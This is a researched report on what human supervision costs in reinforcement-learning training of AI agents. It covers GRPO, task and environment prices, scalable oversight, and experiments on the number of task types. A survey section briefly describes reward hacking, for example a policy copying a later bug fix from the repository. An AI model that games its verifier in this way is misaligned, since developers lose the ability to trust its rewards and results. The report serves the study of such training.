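# The cost of human supervision and the limits of self-generated training signals in self-improving agents

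## What people supply when an agent is trained

An AI agent is a language model that takes actions, such as running commands, editing files, searching the web or clicking through an application, until it completes a task or stops without finishing. Developers usually train a model to predict text and then improve it by reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely.

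The second stage needs tasks, places to attempt them and a way to tell success from failure, and people have supplied most of each. A self-improving agent provides some of these itself. It may invent practice problems, write tests for its own code or grade its own answers. This reduces the need for human effort, which is slow and expensive, but the model can misjudge its own work, and training will then reinforce the mistake.

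### One training step

Bug fixing is one of the simplest cases. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at AI labs and their suppliers for the research group Epoch AI in 2026, describe how such a task is built. Someone picks a code repository, freezes it at a point where a bug makes certain tests fail, and writes an instruction to fix it. The environment consists of the operating system and the tools the agent may use on the repository. The verifier is the program that runs the tests and checks that they pass.

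The training program picks this task from its collection and gives it to the policy. The policy is the model being trained, viewed as a rule for choosing what to write or do next. It makes several rollouts, each a complete attempt from the same starting point. The attempts differ because the model picks its words partly at random. The verifier gives each attempt a reward, such as 1 if all the tests pass and 0 if any fails.

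The algorithm then has to turn those rewards into a change of weights. A common way to do so is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which the Chinese company DeepSeek used for the models it describes in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). GRPO compares each rollout only with the others in its group. If the rewards in a group have mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, a rollout with reward $r_i$ gets the advantage

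$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}.$$

The algorithm multiplies the gradient of each rollout's log-probability by that rollout's advantage. A positive advantage makes the sequence of words and actions more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely. DeepSeek's version also limits how far one update can move the policy and penalises drift from a reference copy of the model.

Suppose one of four rollouts fixes the bug. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.43. The successful rollout gets an advantage of about +1.73, and each failure gets about −0.58. With two successes and two failures, the advantages are +1 and −1.

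Now suppose all four succeed. Every reward equals the mean, so every numerator is zero and the group does not contribute to the weight update. (The standard deviation is also zero, so implementations usually add a tiny constant to it to avoid dividing by zero.) The same happens when all four fail. The policy may have made four different and instructive mistakes, but they all receive the same reward. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) points out that such a group adds almost nothing to the gradient, however many of its rollouts were wrong.

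This matters to whoever writes the tasks, because a task is useful only while the policy sometimes solves it and sometimes does not. If $p$ is the chance that a single rollout succeeds, the expected number of rollouts before a group contains at least one success and one failure is, according to *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025),

$$\frac{1}{p(1-p)} - 1.$$

That comes to 3 rollouts when $p$ is 0.5, about 10 when it is 0.9 and about 50 when it is 0.02. People in the industry seem to work with similar limits. Several who spoke to Barber and Denain wanted a pass rate of at least 2 or 3 percent, or at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. One person suggested dropping a task once the policy solves it about 70 percent of the time.

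*DAPO* (2025), a training system for mathematics from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, discards groups of answers that all received the same score and samples more until the batch is full. Adding this step to the system's other improvements raised the model's accuracy on a 2024 competition exam from 42 to 50 percent. The share of questions with all-correct groups kept rising during training. A fixed set of tasks therefore becomes less useful as the policy improves, and people or an automated system must make harder ones.

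### Costs per task type, per task and per rollout

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), an automatic check of the answer or outcome sets the reward, as the test suite does in bug fixing. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero this way for 10,400 steps, with 32 questions per step and 16 outputs per question, or about 5.3 million scored outputs in all. Programs scored them by matching mathematical answers and running code against test cases. At a minute per output, a person would need about 44 working years to read them.

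The scoring programs needed something to check answers against. The training questions in *DeepSeek-R1* include 26,000 in mathematics with reference answers, 17,000 programming problems with hidden tests, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic problems. In *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) conclude that automatic scoring does not by itself end the need to supervise individual tasks. Every new task still needs its own answer, test or other target.

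The human inputs to training differ mainly in how often somebody has to pay for them.

| Human input | In the bug-fixing case | How often people pay for it |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | Operating system, tools, repository | Once per task type if tasks can share it, otherwise once per task |
| Task | The instruction and the frozen starting point | Once per task |
| Reference answer | A known correct fix, if the verifier needs one | Once per task |
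| Verifier | The program that runs tests, and the tests | Program once per task type, tests once per task |
| Label on a rollout | An engineer's verdict on one attempted fix | Once per rollout |
| Audit | An engineer's inspection of a sample of passing fixes | Repeatedly, during training and afterwards |

The environment row has two answers because practice varies. Barber and Denain report that one simulated spreadsheet application can support hundreds of tasks, whereas a coding environment often holds just one because setting up a repository is relatively cheap. Their interviewees put the cost of most single tasks at $200 to $2,000. Audits recur because a policy keeps producing new kinds of output during training, and these may exploit a verifier flaw that earlier rollouts did not reveal.

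A rough formula puts these together. For $K$ task types with $N$ tasks each and $M$ rollouts per task,

$$\text{human cost} \approx K\,[\,a + N\,(b + Mc)\,] + \text{audits},$$

where $a$ is the cost of whatever a whole task type shares, $b$ the cost of what each task needs for itself, and $c$ the cost of having a person judge one rollout. RLVR brings $c$ close to zero. It leaves $b$ alone, and developers pay $b$ again for every task they add. Self-generated tasks and tests are attempts to shrink $b$, and generated environments are attempts to shrink $a$. The size of $K$ is a separate matter. If practice at one task type improves performance at others, developers can train on fewer types than the agent will eventually meet.

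A training pipeline can automate some tasks and still need people to work on individual outputs. DeepSeek used an earlier model to write test generators for several thousand competition problems, then filtered the resulting tests against submissions already known to be right or wrong. In another part of the same project, annotators rewrote some of the model's reasoning in a more conversational style, a language model imitated their examples, and people checked what it produced.

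### Scalable oversight

AI safety researchers called the general difficulty "scalable oversight" well before RLVR became common. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper et al., 2023) defines the term as the ability to "effectively supervise models given limited resources and bandwidth". The idea goes back to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016), which imagines an agent that tidies an office. Its designers would like to reward it according to how happy the user would be after a few hours of close inspection. That would take too long for every training example, so they settle for something like whether any dirt is visible on the floor, and the reward then diverges from their real aim.

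Others define the term by capability. Anthropic's *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) describes the problem as one of supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. These definitions overlap but emphasize different obstacles, which Ye and Benton (2026) distinguish in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*. Some outputs are too difficult for any person to judge, which has led researchers to methods such as debate, where models argue opposite sides in front of a weaker judge. People are competent to judge other outputs, but the model produces too many, too quickly, for them to review.

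Short stories are among the outputs that people can judge. When Ye and Benton trained a small model to write 1,000-word stories against an expert's scores, they needed on the order of 100,000 scored samples to get strong results. The expert was a stronger language model. A human expert spending ten minutes on each story would have needed about eight working years to score that many.

Most of the evidence on replacing human labels concerns this problem of volume, because testing a substitute signal requires a trusted judgement to compare it with, and on tasks beyond human judgement there may be none. Volume and difficulty can overlap, though. A competent engineer can judge a ten-line fix in minutes, but the record of an agent's work over many hours may take so long to check that its length alone makes it difficult to judge.

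Developers usually respond to the cost of human supervision by delegating it. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) says human oversight is expensive and will stay so. It describes handing the work to a cheaper AI judge during training, but grants that the judge will be less accurate and will typically be weaker than the system it oversees. In *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem*, Buck Shlegeris (2024) raises a less discussed possibility. If larger models learn more from each label, the best plan may be to collect far fewer labels and spend much more on each. Developers could then change how much human judgement training needs, and a forecast that multiplies the current number of labels per task by the future number of tasks could be badly wrong.

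### The five-level ladder

Yang and colleagues arrange training methods on a ladder according to what people must keep supplying while learning goes on.

- L0, per-instance human supervision: people provide an answer, preference or judgement for each training instance.
- L1, human-grounded evaluation: developers encode human criteria once, in a reward model, a rubric or a language model that acts as judge, and reuse them across many rollouts.
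- L2, reward beyond human evaluation: the reward comes from the model's own confidence, from agreement among its answers, from an available reference or from an observable outcome, while tasks and environments still come largely from outside.
- L3, experience beyond human design: models generate, find or select tasks and environments during training, within goals and limits that people set.
- L4, autonomous co-evolution: tasks, rewards and policy change together in a lasting loop, and people contribute intent, safety constraints and independent oversight.

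A single system can occupy several levels. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method behind many chatbots, collects human preferences (L0) and trains a reusable reward model on them (L1). RLVR is harder to place. Yang and colleagues put mathematics and code with a separate answer or test suite for each task at L0, yet they count rewards from available references and from running code under L2. They acknowledge that the boundaries blur and that an expert may have written the reference that a program applies. For questions of cost, the L0 classification is more informative when each new task needs a new human-made target. A game with fixed rules does not need one, because the same rules can score any number of new matches.

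The paper stresses that the upper levels still depend on people. Human intent now enters through objectives, starting data, tools, environments and audits. Every closed-loop system the paper discusses keeps some outside structure, whether a fixed runtime, fixed game rules, an external source of tasks or an external objective. The paper also warns that checking a generated simulator or test suite may require much of the supervision that generating it was meant to save.

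The ladder shows where people put in effort, but not how much. An environment that took a team of engineers a year to build is on the same rung as one that took an afternoon, provided nobody has to intervene in either during training. As Yang and colleagues point out, a higher rung also does not mean a more capable or more reliable agent.

### Verifiability and coverage

Replacing people with automatic or self-generated signals depends on two assumptions. One is that the tasks are verifiable enough, meaning that success can be checked cheaply and correctly without a person judging each rollout. Bug fixing meets this condition fairly well, though automatic checkers make mistakes. Unit tests also give the same reward to every solution that passes, although a researcher told Barber and Denain that some of the many passing solutions make better engineering trade-offs than others.

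The other assumption is that the training tasks and their verifiers cover enough of what the agent will encounter in use. A better reward cannot make up for a gap in coverage. Yang and colleagues note that training may raise performance within a narrow set of tasks without revealing anything about domains outside it.

Answers are easy to verify if training is limited to problems that are easy to check. DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of its training questions for *DeepSeek-R1* because their correctness is difficult to determine, and only later trained a separate model to verify them. *DAPO* selected or converted 17,000 questions to have a single integer as the answer, so that a simple rule could check them. Where a solution had the form $(a+\sqrt{b})/c$, a language model rewrote the question to ask for $a+b+c$. This makes the checker very dependable, but the policy gets no practice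 on problems whose solution is an argument.

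## Survey evidence on what each new kind of task costs

Wider coverage requires more task types, and someone has to build each one. AI labs build some themselves and buy many of the rest from outside firms, usually under confidential contracts. Most of what outsiders know about the cost therefore comes from people in the industry who agreed to talk about it.

Barber and Denain held calls with nine such people and got written answers from another nine. Four more only checked the findings. The 18 worked at start-ups that build environments, at frontier labs and at "neolabs", which are younger model developers. The results appeared in a newsletter that Epoch AI reserves for informal and opinionated pieces, and the views are Barber and Denain's own. The interviewees were not a random sample, and several of the prices come from one or two people. Many of the interviewees also sell environments,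 which gives them a reason to describe demand as strong and good tasks as hard to make. The price of a single task is better supported, because a seller gave it and a neolab researcher confirmed it.

### What labs pay

A task usually costs $200 to $2,000. One founder said that an especially complex software engineering task can cost $20,000, but that this is rare.

Environments vary more in price. In *RL Environments and RL for Science*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, Kourabi and Patel (2026) report that a working replica of a website costs about $20,000. They write that OpenAI has bought hundreds of these replicas to train its ChatGPT Agent, which at that price would have cost about $2 million per hundred. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees put a close copy of a complex product, such as the messaging application Slack, at around $300,000. *Don't Build an RL Environment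 Startup*, by the blogger andersonbcdefg, puts copies of business software at hundreds of thousands of dollars, and sometimes millions. Quality presumably explains part of the gap between website replicas and copies of complex products. A lab researcher complained to Barber and Denain that many sellers have an AI model throw together a buggy website, which is useless for training.

Two founders independently said that labs pay four to five times as much for an exclusive deal as for one that lets the seller supply other labs. That is roughly the premium we would expect if sellers otherwise hope to find four or five customers. The price one lab pays without exclusivity can therefore understate the human effort behind a task, because several buyers share the cost.

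The price of a task has to cover checking it as well as writing it. When a task falls below the 2 to 3 percent pass rate that buyers want, every rollout may fail, and the reviewer then cannot tell from the scores whether the task is very hard or impossible. One founder would accept such a task only if another annotator had solved it without seeing the answer, which means paying a second expert.

Verifiers also take repeated work. The interviewees' most common worry about quality was reward hacking, in which a policy gains reward by exploiting a flaw in the verifier or environment without doing the intended task. In a bug-fixing task, for instance, the policy may look up later versions of the repository and copy the fix. A founder said it takes "many many iterations" to check a task for reward hacking.

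Several interviewees named quality control as the main obstacle to making more tasks. One founder said that experts are fairly easy to find but hard to manage. A neolab researcher wondered how to be sure that contractors were not using language models to do the work. Another founder said that the difficulty of producing more tasks at the required quality limited the company's revenue.

Brendan Foody runs Mercor, a company that recruits experts to train and evaluate AI models. In July 2026 Mercor bought Deeptune, a start-up that had recreated hundreds of business applications over two years. Riley (2026) reports in *Mercor buys Deeptune to build training environments for AI agents* that, according to Foody, a model can now learn almost any task that people can clearly define and score, and the constraint has shifted to environments. Foody has a commercial interest in this claim, because he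 had just bought a company that makes environments. The claim also applies only to tasks that people can define and score, which Barber and Denain's interviewees found difficult to do reliably.

### An illustrative cost account

These prices are inputs to the earlier cost formula. When a program scores the rollouts, the cost of one task type is the price of its environment, plus the number of tasks times the price per task, plus the cost of audits.

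A task type that needs a $20,000 environment and 500 tasks at $500 each would cost $270,000 before audits. If every task type cost the same, 10 types would cost $2.7 million and 1,000 types would cost $270 million. These figures are an illustration, not an estimate of any lab's spending.

Now suppose that no automatic verifier exists and the developer pays an expert $50 to judge each rollout. With 200 attempts at each of the 500 tasks, judging all 100,000 rollouts would cost $5 million per task type.

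| Number of task types | Environments and tasks | Expert judgement of every rollout |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $270,000 | $5 million |
| 10 | $2.7 million | $50 million |
| 1,000 | $270 million | $5 billion |

The comparison favours the experts because they need something to judge, so a developer who relies on them must still pay for the environment and at least part of the work on each task. Even if the whole $270,000 were charged to the automatic verifier, it would break even after 5,400 judgements, or about 11 per task.

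Tasks make up 93 percent of the $270,000. Halving the price of a task would save $125,000, while halving the price of the environment would save $10,000. The total also depends on which prices one picks from the reported ranges. A task type costs $120,000 if each task costs $200, and $1.3 million if each task costs $2,000 and the environment costs $300,000. A thousand task types would therefore cost between $120 million and $1.3 billion, before any audits.

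If an expert audited one rollout in a hundred at the same $50, the cost of each task type would rise by $50,000, or nearly a fifth. Whether one in a hundred is enough depends on how often the tests are flawed.

Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report by the news site The Information that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. At $270,000 each, $1 billion would buy about 3,700 task types. Nobody knows how many types exist. Foody (2026), in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, counts more than 800 occupations in the United States alone and writes that each contains workflows on which nobody has yet evaluated models. If each had ten such workflows, there would be 8,000 task types, which would cost about $2.2 billion at the same price. But Foody was announcing that Mercor had raised $750 million, and a large number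 of untested occupations would make Mercor more attractive to investors. Occupations also overlap, so the number of distinct task types would be smaller. For example, bookkeepers and office managers both file expense reports, and a developer would only have to pay for that task type once.

### Why the total need not be proportional

The account multiplies one price by the number of types, and real costs could grow more slowly or more quickly than that.

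Developers can reuse environments, and Kourabi and Patel describe the website replicas as a one-time purchase that labs keep for training later models. Labs can also combine environments. With a copy of Slack, a browser and a code editor, a developer can build a task in which the agent starts on some software and gets a message halfway through asking for a different feature. Ten applications make 45 pairs. Each new combination still needs its own tasks, though, and in the example a free environment would cut the total cost by only 7 percent. Reuse saves more when the environment is expensive. A $300,000 environment is more than half the cost of a task type with 500 tasks at $500 each.

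Large savings would have to come from cheaper tasks, as they already do in coding. Kourabi and Patel describe SWE-rebench, an automated pipeline that starts from 450,000 pull requests (changes that programmers have proposed to shared code). The pipeline keeps those that fixed a described problem and came with tests. A language model works out how to install each project, and a program then confirms that at least one test fails before the fix and that all the relevant tests pass after it. This leaves 21,336 tasks, just under 5 percent of the original pull requests. DeepSeek used 24,667 coding tasks from the code-sharing site GitHub to train its V3.2 model. At $500 each, they would have cost over $12 million.

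Programmers had already done most of the work behind those tasks, for other reasons, when they described the bugs, fixed them and wrote the tests. Few other occupations leave a public record of this kind. For example, no large archive of expense reports pairs each report with a program that checks it.

Shared skills could also reduce the cost by letting a developer leave out some types of task. A neolab researcher told Barber and Denain that tasks should resemble one another and draw on common skills. Only training experiments can show how many types a developer could leave out.

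Other costs, such as coordinating suppliers, grow with the range of tasks. Kourabi and Patel believe that Anthropic works with more than a dozen environment companies, and that the overhead led it to set common technical requirements and build a platform for dealing with them. Later task types may also be harder to build. As andersonbcdefg points out, the shopping and food delivery sites have already been cloned, and a seller who needs something new may have to simulate heart surgery.

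Laboratory science is even more expensive. According to Kourabi and Patel, a single biological experiment can take hours and cost hundreds or thousands of dollars. A program can grade 64 attempts at a coding task for a trivial sum, but at $500 per experiment, 64 attempts at one laboratory task would cost $32,000. Even if no person judges the results, each extra rollout requires materials and laboratory time.

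The total cost depends heavily on whether the average cost per type rises or falls as types are added. Going from 10 types to 1,000 takes between six and seven doublings. If the average cost stayed constant, 1,000 types would cost about $270 million. They would cost about $134 million if the average fell by 10 percent with each doubling, and about $509 million if it rose by 10 percent. Both rates are invented, and the interviews contain no data for estimating the real one.

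### Compute per task

Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) argue in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* that the price of a task should rise. They wrote it in August 2025 for Mechanize, a company that builds and sells environments, and it ends by inviting readers to apply for a job there.

Their argument starts from the cost of attempting a task. They take the price that customers then paid for output from xAI's Grok 4 model, $15 per million tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). In their experience an attempt at a frontier training task already ran to about 100,000 tokens, and Epoch AI had found that the length was growing about fivefold a year, so they assume 500,000. With 64 rollouts per task, as in the training of DeepSeek-R1, one training run costs

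$$\frac{500{,}000 \times 15 \times 64}{1{,}000{,}000} = 480$$

dollars per task. Labs use a task several times across research and production runs. Assuming five uses, the compute comes to $2,400 per task.

Erdil and colleagues then argued that compute and task quality are complements, meaning that each is worth little without enough of the other. A lab that spends $2,400 of compute on a $100 task wastes most of the compute. They concluded that labs should not spend much less than $500 on a task at the time, and predicted that this figure would rise to a few thousand dollars within about a year. They also expected labs to move from automatically generated tasks and large pools of low-paid contractors to full-time experts who spend months on the work. Their firm offers expensive tasks, so it stands to benefit if labs accept these conclusions.

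The $2,400 is probably too high for a typical task. It values compute at the price charged to customers, which includes a margin. If the true cost were a third of that price, the figure would be $800. Many training tasks also need far fewer than 500,000 tokens. Barber and Denain's interviewees, who spoke some months after the forecast, still put most tasks at $2,000 or less. Total budgets also suggest that labs spend very different amounts on the two inputs. Barber and Denain compare the $1 billion that Anthropic discussed with a projected $19 billion for OpenAI's research and development compute in 2026, and they expect compute spending to far exceed environment spending even after allowing for the difference in size between the companies.

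Still, the weaker form of the argument is hard to dismiss. As attempts get longer and more expensive, a badly made task wastes more money, so it makes sense to pay people more to get it right. Automatic scoring removes the cost of human labor for each rollout but may well raise it for each task. In the illustration, 200 rollouts at Mechanize's figure of $7.50 each come to $1,500 of compute per task and $750,000 per task type, almost three times what the developer paid for the environment and the tasks.

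### Expert pay and vendor revenue

Kourabi and Patel describe contractors in this market designing tasks, writing expected solutions, specifying how a program should assign reward and sometimes grading what the model produces. Some write rubrics, which are scoring guides that a language model can apply to many answers.

In October 2026 Bloomberg reported what recruiters were offering for such work, and PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) repeats its figures: up to $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys, $170 for specialists in condensed matter physics and up to $120 for software engineers. EconoTimes' *AI Training Listings Offer Civil Rights Attorneys Up to $400 an Hour* (2026) covers the same listings and adds a reported average of $110 an hour at Mercor. It cautions that the listings do not show how common specialist assignments are or how steadily contractors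 can find paid hours. Some published figures are higher, such as the one in the headline of Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026), but the average is a better guide to what labs usually pay for.

The $50 per judgement in the cost account pays for about 27 minutes of work at $110 an hour, or seven and a half minutes at $400 an hour. If an attorney charging $400 an hour needed half an hour per rollout, each judgement would cost $200, and judging 100,000 rollouts would cost $20 million instead of $5 million.

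The same scarcity raises the price of tasks. Mercor pays about two-thirds of its revenue to contractors. At that split, the expert would receive around $333 of a $500 task, enough for three hours at the average rate. If the expert were an attorney charging $400 an hour, the same three hours would raise the task's price to $1,800. A task type with 500 such tasks would then cost $920,000, including its environment, more than three times the original figure for the same number of tasks and hours of work.

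The two-thirds figure comes from a Mercor financial document obtained by The Information. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026) summarises The Information's account in Chinese. Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, up 70 percent on a year earlier and more than in the whole of 2025. About 91 percent of that revenue came from companies that build foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which others build products.

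Two-thirds of $614 million is about $410 million. At $110 an hour, that would pay for about 3.7 million hours of work, or roughly 3,700 people working full time for half a year. According to Foody's announcement, Mercor's network has more than five million experts. Split evenly, $410 million would be about $82 each, so most members can have done little or no paid work in those months. Advisor Perspectives reported that Mercor was paying around 30,000 people by the hour in February.

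Mercor expects to spend a smaller share of its revenue on contractors. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of providing the service, was 27 percent in 2025 and 33 percent in the second quarter of 2026, and the company forecasts 56 percent by 2030. That would leave at most 44 percent for contractors. This does not imply that AI labs will need fewer experts, because Mercor also expects most of its revenue to come from other kinds of customer by then, and a smaller share of a much larger total could still pay for more hours.

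Firms that mainly sell environments have also grown, from a smaller base. Fleet, which builds copies of popular applications, increased its annualised revenue from $1 million late in one year to more than $60 million the next, according to The Information, which cited one person with knowledge of the company's funding talks. Fleet calculates annualised revenue by multiplying its latest quarter's revenue by four, so the later figure corresponds to about $15 million of actual sales in that quarter.

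Labs have thus paid more for human work while extending automatic scoring to more kinds of task. Revenue figures don't show why. Labs may have bought more task types, more tasks of each type, or the same number of tasks from better-paid people. Mercor also sells evaluation, which does not train models.

### What labs buy and what training needs

The harder problem is that all these figures are prices, which show what labs were willing to buy, and a lab may buy much more supervision than learning requires. This is likely because a company about to spend $750,000 on compute for a task type has little reason to economise on the tasks. If 100 tasks would have worked as well as 500, it may never find out.

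Sellers often do not know how their customers use environments either. One founder told Barber and Denain that it was "pretty hard to answer" how much customers used them for reinforcement learning and how much for producing good examples for a model to copy. Another said that labs behind the frontier lean towards copying examples, because large reinforcement learning runs are difficult to set up. The two uses need different amounts of supervision, since copying requires only one good attempt, while reinforcement learning requires many attempts and a verifier that can tell them apart.

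Market figures can also be too low. One founder said labs had recently brought substantially more of the work in-house, where it has no market price. Companies such as Cursor, which makes a coding tool, can build tasks from records of their users' work, which they get without a contract.

A lab that bought 500 tasks in each of 1,000 types may therefore have needed all of them, only a tenth of them, or more than it could afford. Finding out would require training the same model on different numbers of task types and testing it on types left out of its training.

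## Experiments that vary the number of task types

Several research groups have run small versions of that experiment, and a theorem from the 1990s gives a prediction to compare with their results.

### The multi-task bound

Baxter (1995), in *Learning Internal Representations*, studied a learner that faces many related problems, such as recognising each character in several alphabets. One part of the learner turns the raw image into an internal representation, which every problem shares. A second, simpler part uses the representation to answer one problem, such as whether the image shows a "1". With $n$ problems, the number of labelled examples the learner needs for each is at most about

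$$m = O\!\left(a + \frac{b}{n}\right).$$

Here $a$ is roughly the number of examples a learner needs for one problem once it has the right representation, and $b$ is roughly the number it needs to find that representation. The $O$ notation omits constant factors. A learner that tackles every problem separately needs $O(a+b)$ examples for each.

If each problem is a task type, the total for $n$ types is about $an + b$. Suppose $a$ is 50 and $b$ is 10,000, and ignore the constants.

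| Task types | Examples per type | Total with sharing | Total without sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,050 | 10,050 | 10,050 |
| 100 | 150 | 15,000 | 1,005,000 |
| 10,000 | 51 | 510,000 | 100,500,000 |

Sharing greatly reduces the number of examples needed per type, but each additional type always requires at least 50. If an example is a task priced at $500, that is $25,000 per type, excluding the environment. Going from 100 types to 200 cuts the average number of examples per type by a third, while going from 10,000 to 20,000 cuts it by about 1 percent. A forecast that assumes the same percentage drop with every doubling would eventually be too optimistic.

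In *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning*, Baxter (2011) requires that the problems come at random from one distribution of related problems, and that the representations the learner can find include a good shared one. If the problems have no useful features to share, adding more problems saves nothing. The formula gives an upper limit on what the learner needs, although Baxter proves a matching lower limit for one class of neural networks.

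For task types not seen in training, the theorem guarantees a suitable representation only after training on a number of types proportional to $b$, and the learner still needs about $a$ examples of each new type. For neural networks, $b$ grows with the number of weights in the shared part. Applied literally to a model with 1.5 billion weights, the guarantee would require roughly a billion task types. The formula is therefore a better guide to the shape of the cost curve than to the actual costs.

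Language models also start ahead of Baxter's learner, because pre-training has already given them a representation. *A Bayesian/Information Theoretic Model of Bias Learning* (2019) reworks the theory to measure information instead of counting examples. There, a learner that already knows the true prior (roughly, what the problems have in common) gains nothing by learning several problems at once. Pre-training may therefore have already covered much of $b$, leaving developers mainly with $a$. The theory only loosely fits agent training anyway, since Baxter's learner receives labelled examples and an agent has to produce its own attempts.

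### From 1 environment to 256

Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2026) test the widest range of task-type counts in *RLVE*. They built 400 environments by hand, each with a question template, a program that generates problems at adjustable difficulty and a program that scores the answers. Each environment is in effect a single task type with an endless supply of tasks. In one, the model has to sort a list; in another, it has to solve a Sudoku; and in a third, it has to find a path that visits every point in a network exactly once.

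They set aside 50 environments at random and generated 50 problems from each, for a fixed test of 2,500 problems. They formed four nested collections from the other 350, with 1, 4, 16 and 256 environments. The smallest contains only multiplication, and the second adds division, sorting and a number game. They trained four models on each collection with identical settings: a 7-billion-parameter base model, and three 1.5-billion-parameter models that other developers had already trained to reason.

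For all four models, training on larger collections led to higher accuracy on the 50 environments left out of training. Zeng and colleagues show the size of the improvement only in training curves, so they don't give the numbers needed to estimate $a$ and $b$. The number of environments also grows unevenly, by a factor of 4 in each of the first two steps and 16 in the last. They tested only one sequence of collections, so some of the improvement may come from which environments were added at each step rather than how many.

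The smallest collection did worst even though its multiplication environment can generate new problems forever, so lack of data cannot explain the result. The problems also kept getting harder, because the program added a harder level whenever the policy got at least 90 percent of the hardest current problems right. The same group also tried training on sorting or multiplication alone with a fixed, low ceiling on difficulty. The policy mastered all the available problems, so its rewards no longer varied and learning stopped. Adjustable difficulty prevented this, but the policy kept getting useful rewards only for multiplying.

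Baxter gives an extreme example of this. A representation that outputs "yes" for any image of a "1" and "no" for anything else is perfect for recognising that digit but useless for every other character. More images of a "1" would not reveal the fault. His theorem for new problems therefore requires both enough problems and enough examples of each, and extra examples cannot make up for too few problems, or the reverse.

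After 400 updates on 128 problems each, each run has used 51,200 problems. These are all multiplications in the run with one environment, while in the run with 256 environments, about 200 come from each environment.

### One budget, four coding environments

Sancaktar, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data*, tested the trade-off more directly by comparing 20,000 problems from one environment with 5,000 problems from each of four environments.

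Three of the four environments are built from a program, an input and an output. In induction, the policy gets a description and some input-output pairs, and writes the program. In deduction it predicts the output, and in abduction it finds an input that would produce a given output. In the fourth environment, fuzzing, it must find a valid input that makes a test fail.

The researchers first trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. It did better on two mathematics tests when its training problems were spread over four environments than when it trained on induction alone. On a coding test, it did slightly worse with one attempt at each problem but was more likely to succeed at least once in ten. Training on the four environments showed the same pattern when compared with training on 25,000 real programming-contest problems. A Llama model of similar size also did better in mathematics, and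 in coding with ten attempts, when trained on the four synthetic environments than on the real problems. Increasing the number of real problems from 25,000 to 81,000 brought no proportional gain.

This is good evidence that variety can help more than volume, but the single environment was always induction, so we can't tell whether the gain came from variety or from adding one particular task type. Deduction, for example, makes the policy trace a program step by step without running it, which may itself be good practice for mathematics.

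Adding variety also took unusually little human work here. A language model wrote the problems from snippets of existing code, and a computer ran the programs to get the correct outputs. One program could in principle supply an induction, a deduction and an abduction problem. People had to devise only four sets of rules and rewards, whereas a replica of a new business application can reuse much less of the last one.

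### Environments written by models

*EnvFactory* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) automated building environments as well as tasks. A search agent looks for gaps in the existing collection and reads documentation for real online services. A coding agent designs a database and writes the tools, such as one that lists hotels and one that books a room. A testing agent then checks that the tools run, return the expected results and change the database correctly. If a test fails, the testing agent sends the coding agent an error report, and the two repeat the process until every test passes or they reach a revision limit.

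To make tasks, the system picks a sequence of tools that depend on one another and has a model write requests that would require them. It then makes the requests less explicit, as real customers' requests might be. The system produced 85 environments with 842 tools in seven domains, and 2,575 training conversations.

Xu and colleagues trained three sizes of Qwen3 model on 50, 75 and all 85 environments. Scores on a test of using software tools over several turns rose each time, but the second gain was smaller. They interpret this as diminishing returns and suggest that later environments may repeat tool logic from earlier ones.

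However, the first step added 25 environments and the second added only 10. If every environment contributed equally, the second gain would be 40 percent of the first. We would therefore expect a smaller second gain even without diminishing returns, and three data points are too few to establish a curve.

Other work does suggest that the gains flatten. *Environment Scaling for Interactive Agentic Experience Collection* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, names the falling benefit of each added environment as a key challenge. In *EnvHarness*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that performance on a bug-fixing benchmark levelled off with more environments, whether human-built or model-generated. They were presenting an alternative to both, so they had reason to emphasise the result.

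The number of environments poorly predicts what a policy will learn. Xu and colleagues compared their models with versions that two other groups had trained on larger collections of environments, AWM and EnvScaler. The scores are averages over four tests of tool use.

| Training collection | Environments | Training tasks | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 24.09 | 29.23 |
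| AWM | 526 | 3,315 | 25.47 | 28.65 |
| EnvScaler | 191 | 11,572 | 29.56 | 32.72 |
| EnvFactory | 85 | 2,575 | 30.77 | 33.40 |

The largest collection gave the weakest results, and the bigger model performed slightly worse after training on it than with no extra training. The three groups also used different tasks and training methods, so this doesn't mean that fewer environments are better. But we learn little about how well a developer's environments work from a report that there are 500 of them.

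### What people still do

Zeng and colleagues tried having leading language models build RLVE's environments, but judged the quality too low without human help. The models had trouble writing unambiguous questions, generating valid and varied problems, and building verifiers that could handle unexpected answers. They were especially weak at finding problems that are hard to solve but easy to check.

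Integration is one such problem. A function picked at random may have no usable integral, so RLVE's program starts with the answer. It generates a function, differentiates it and gives the derivative to the policy, which has to recover the original function up to a constant. The verifier differentiates the policy's answer and compares the result with the derivative it was given. A person had to design this procedure, but it can then generate any number of problems without further human labels.

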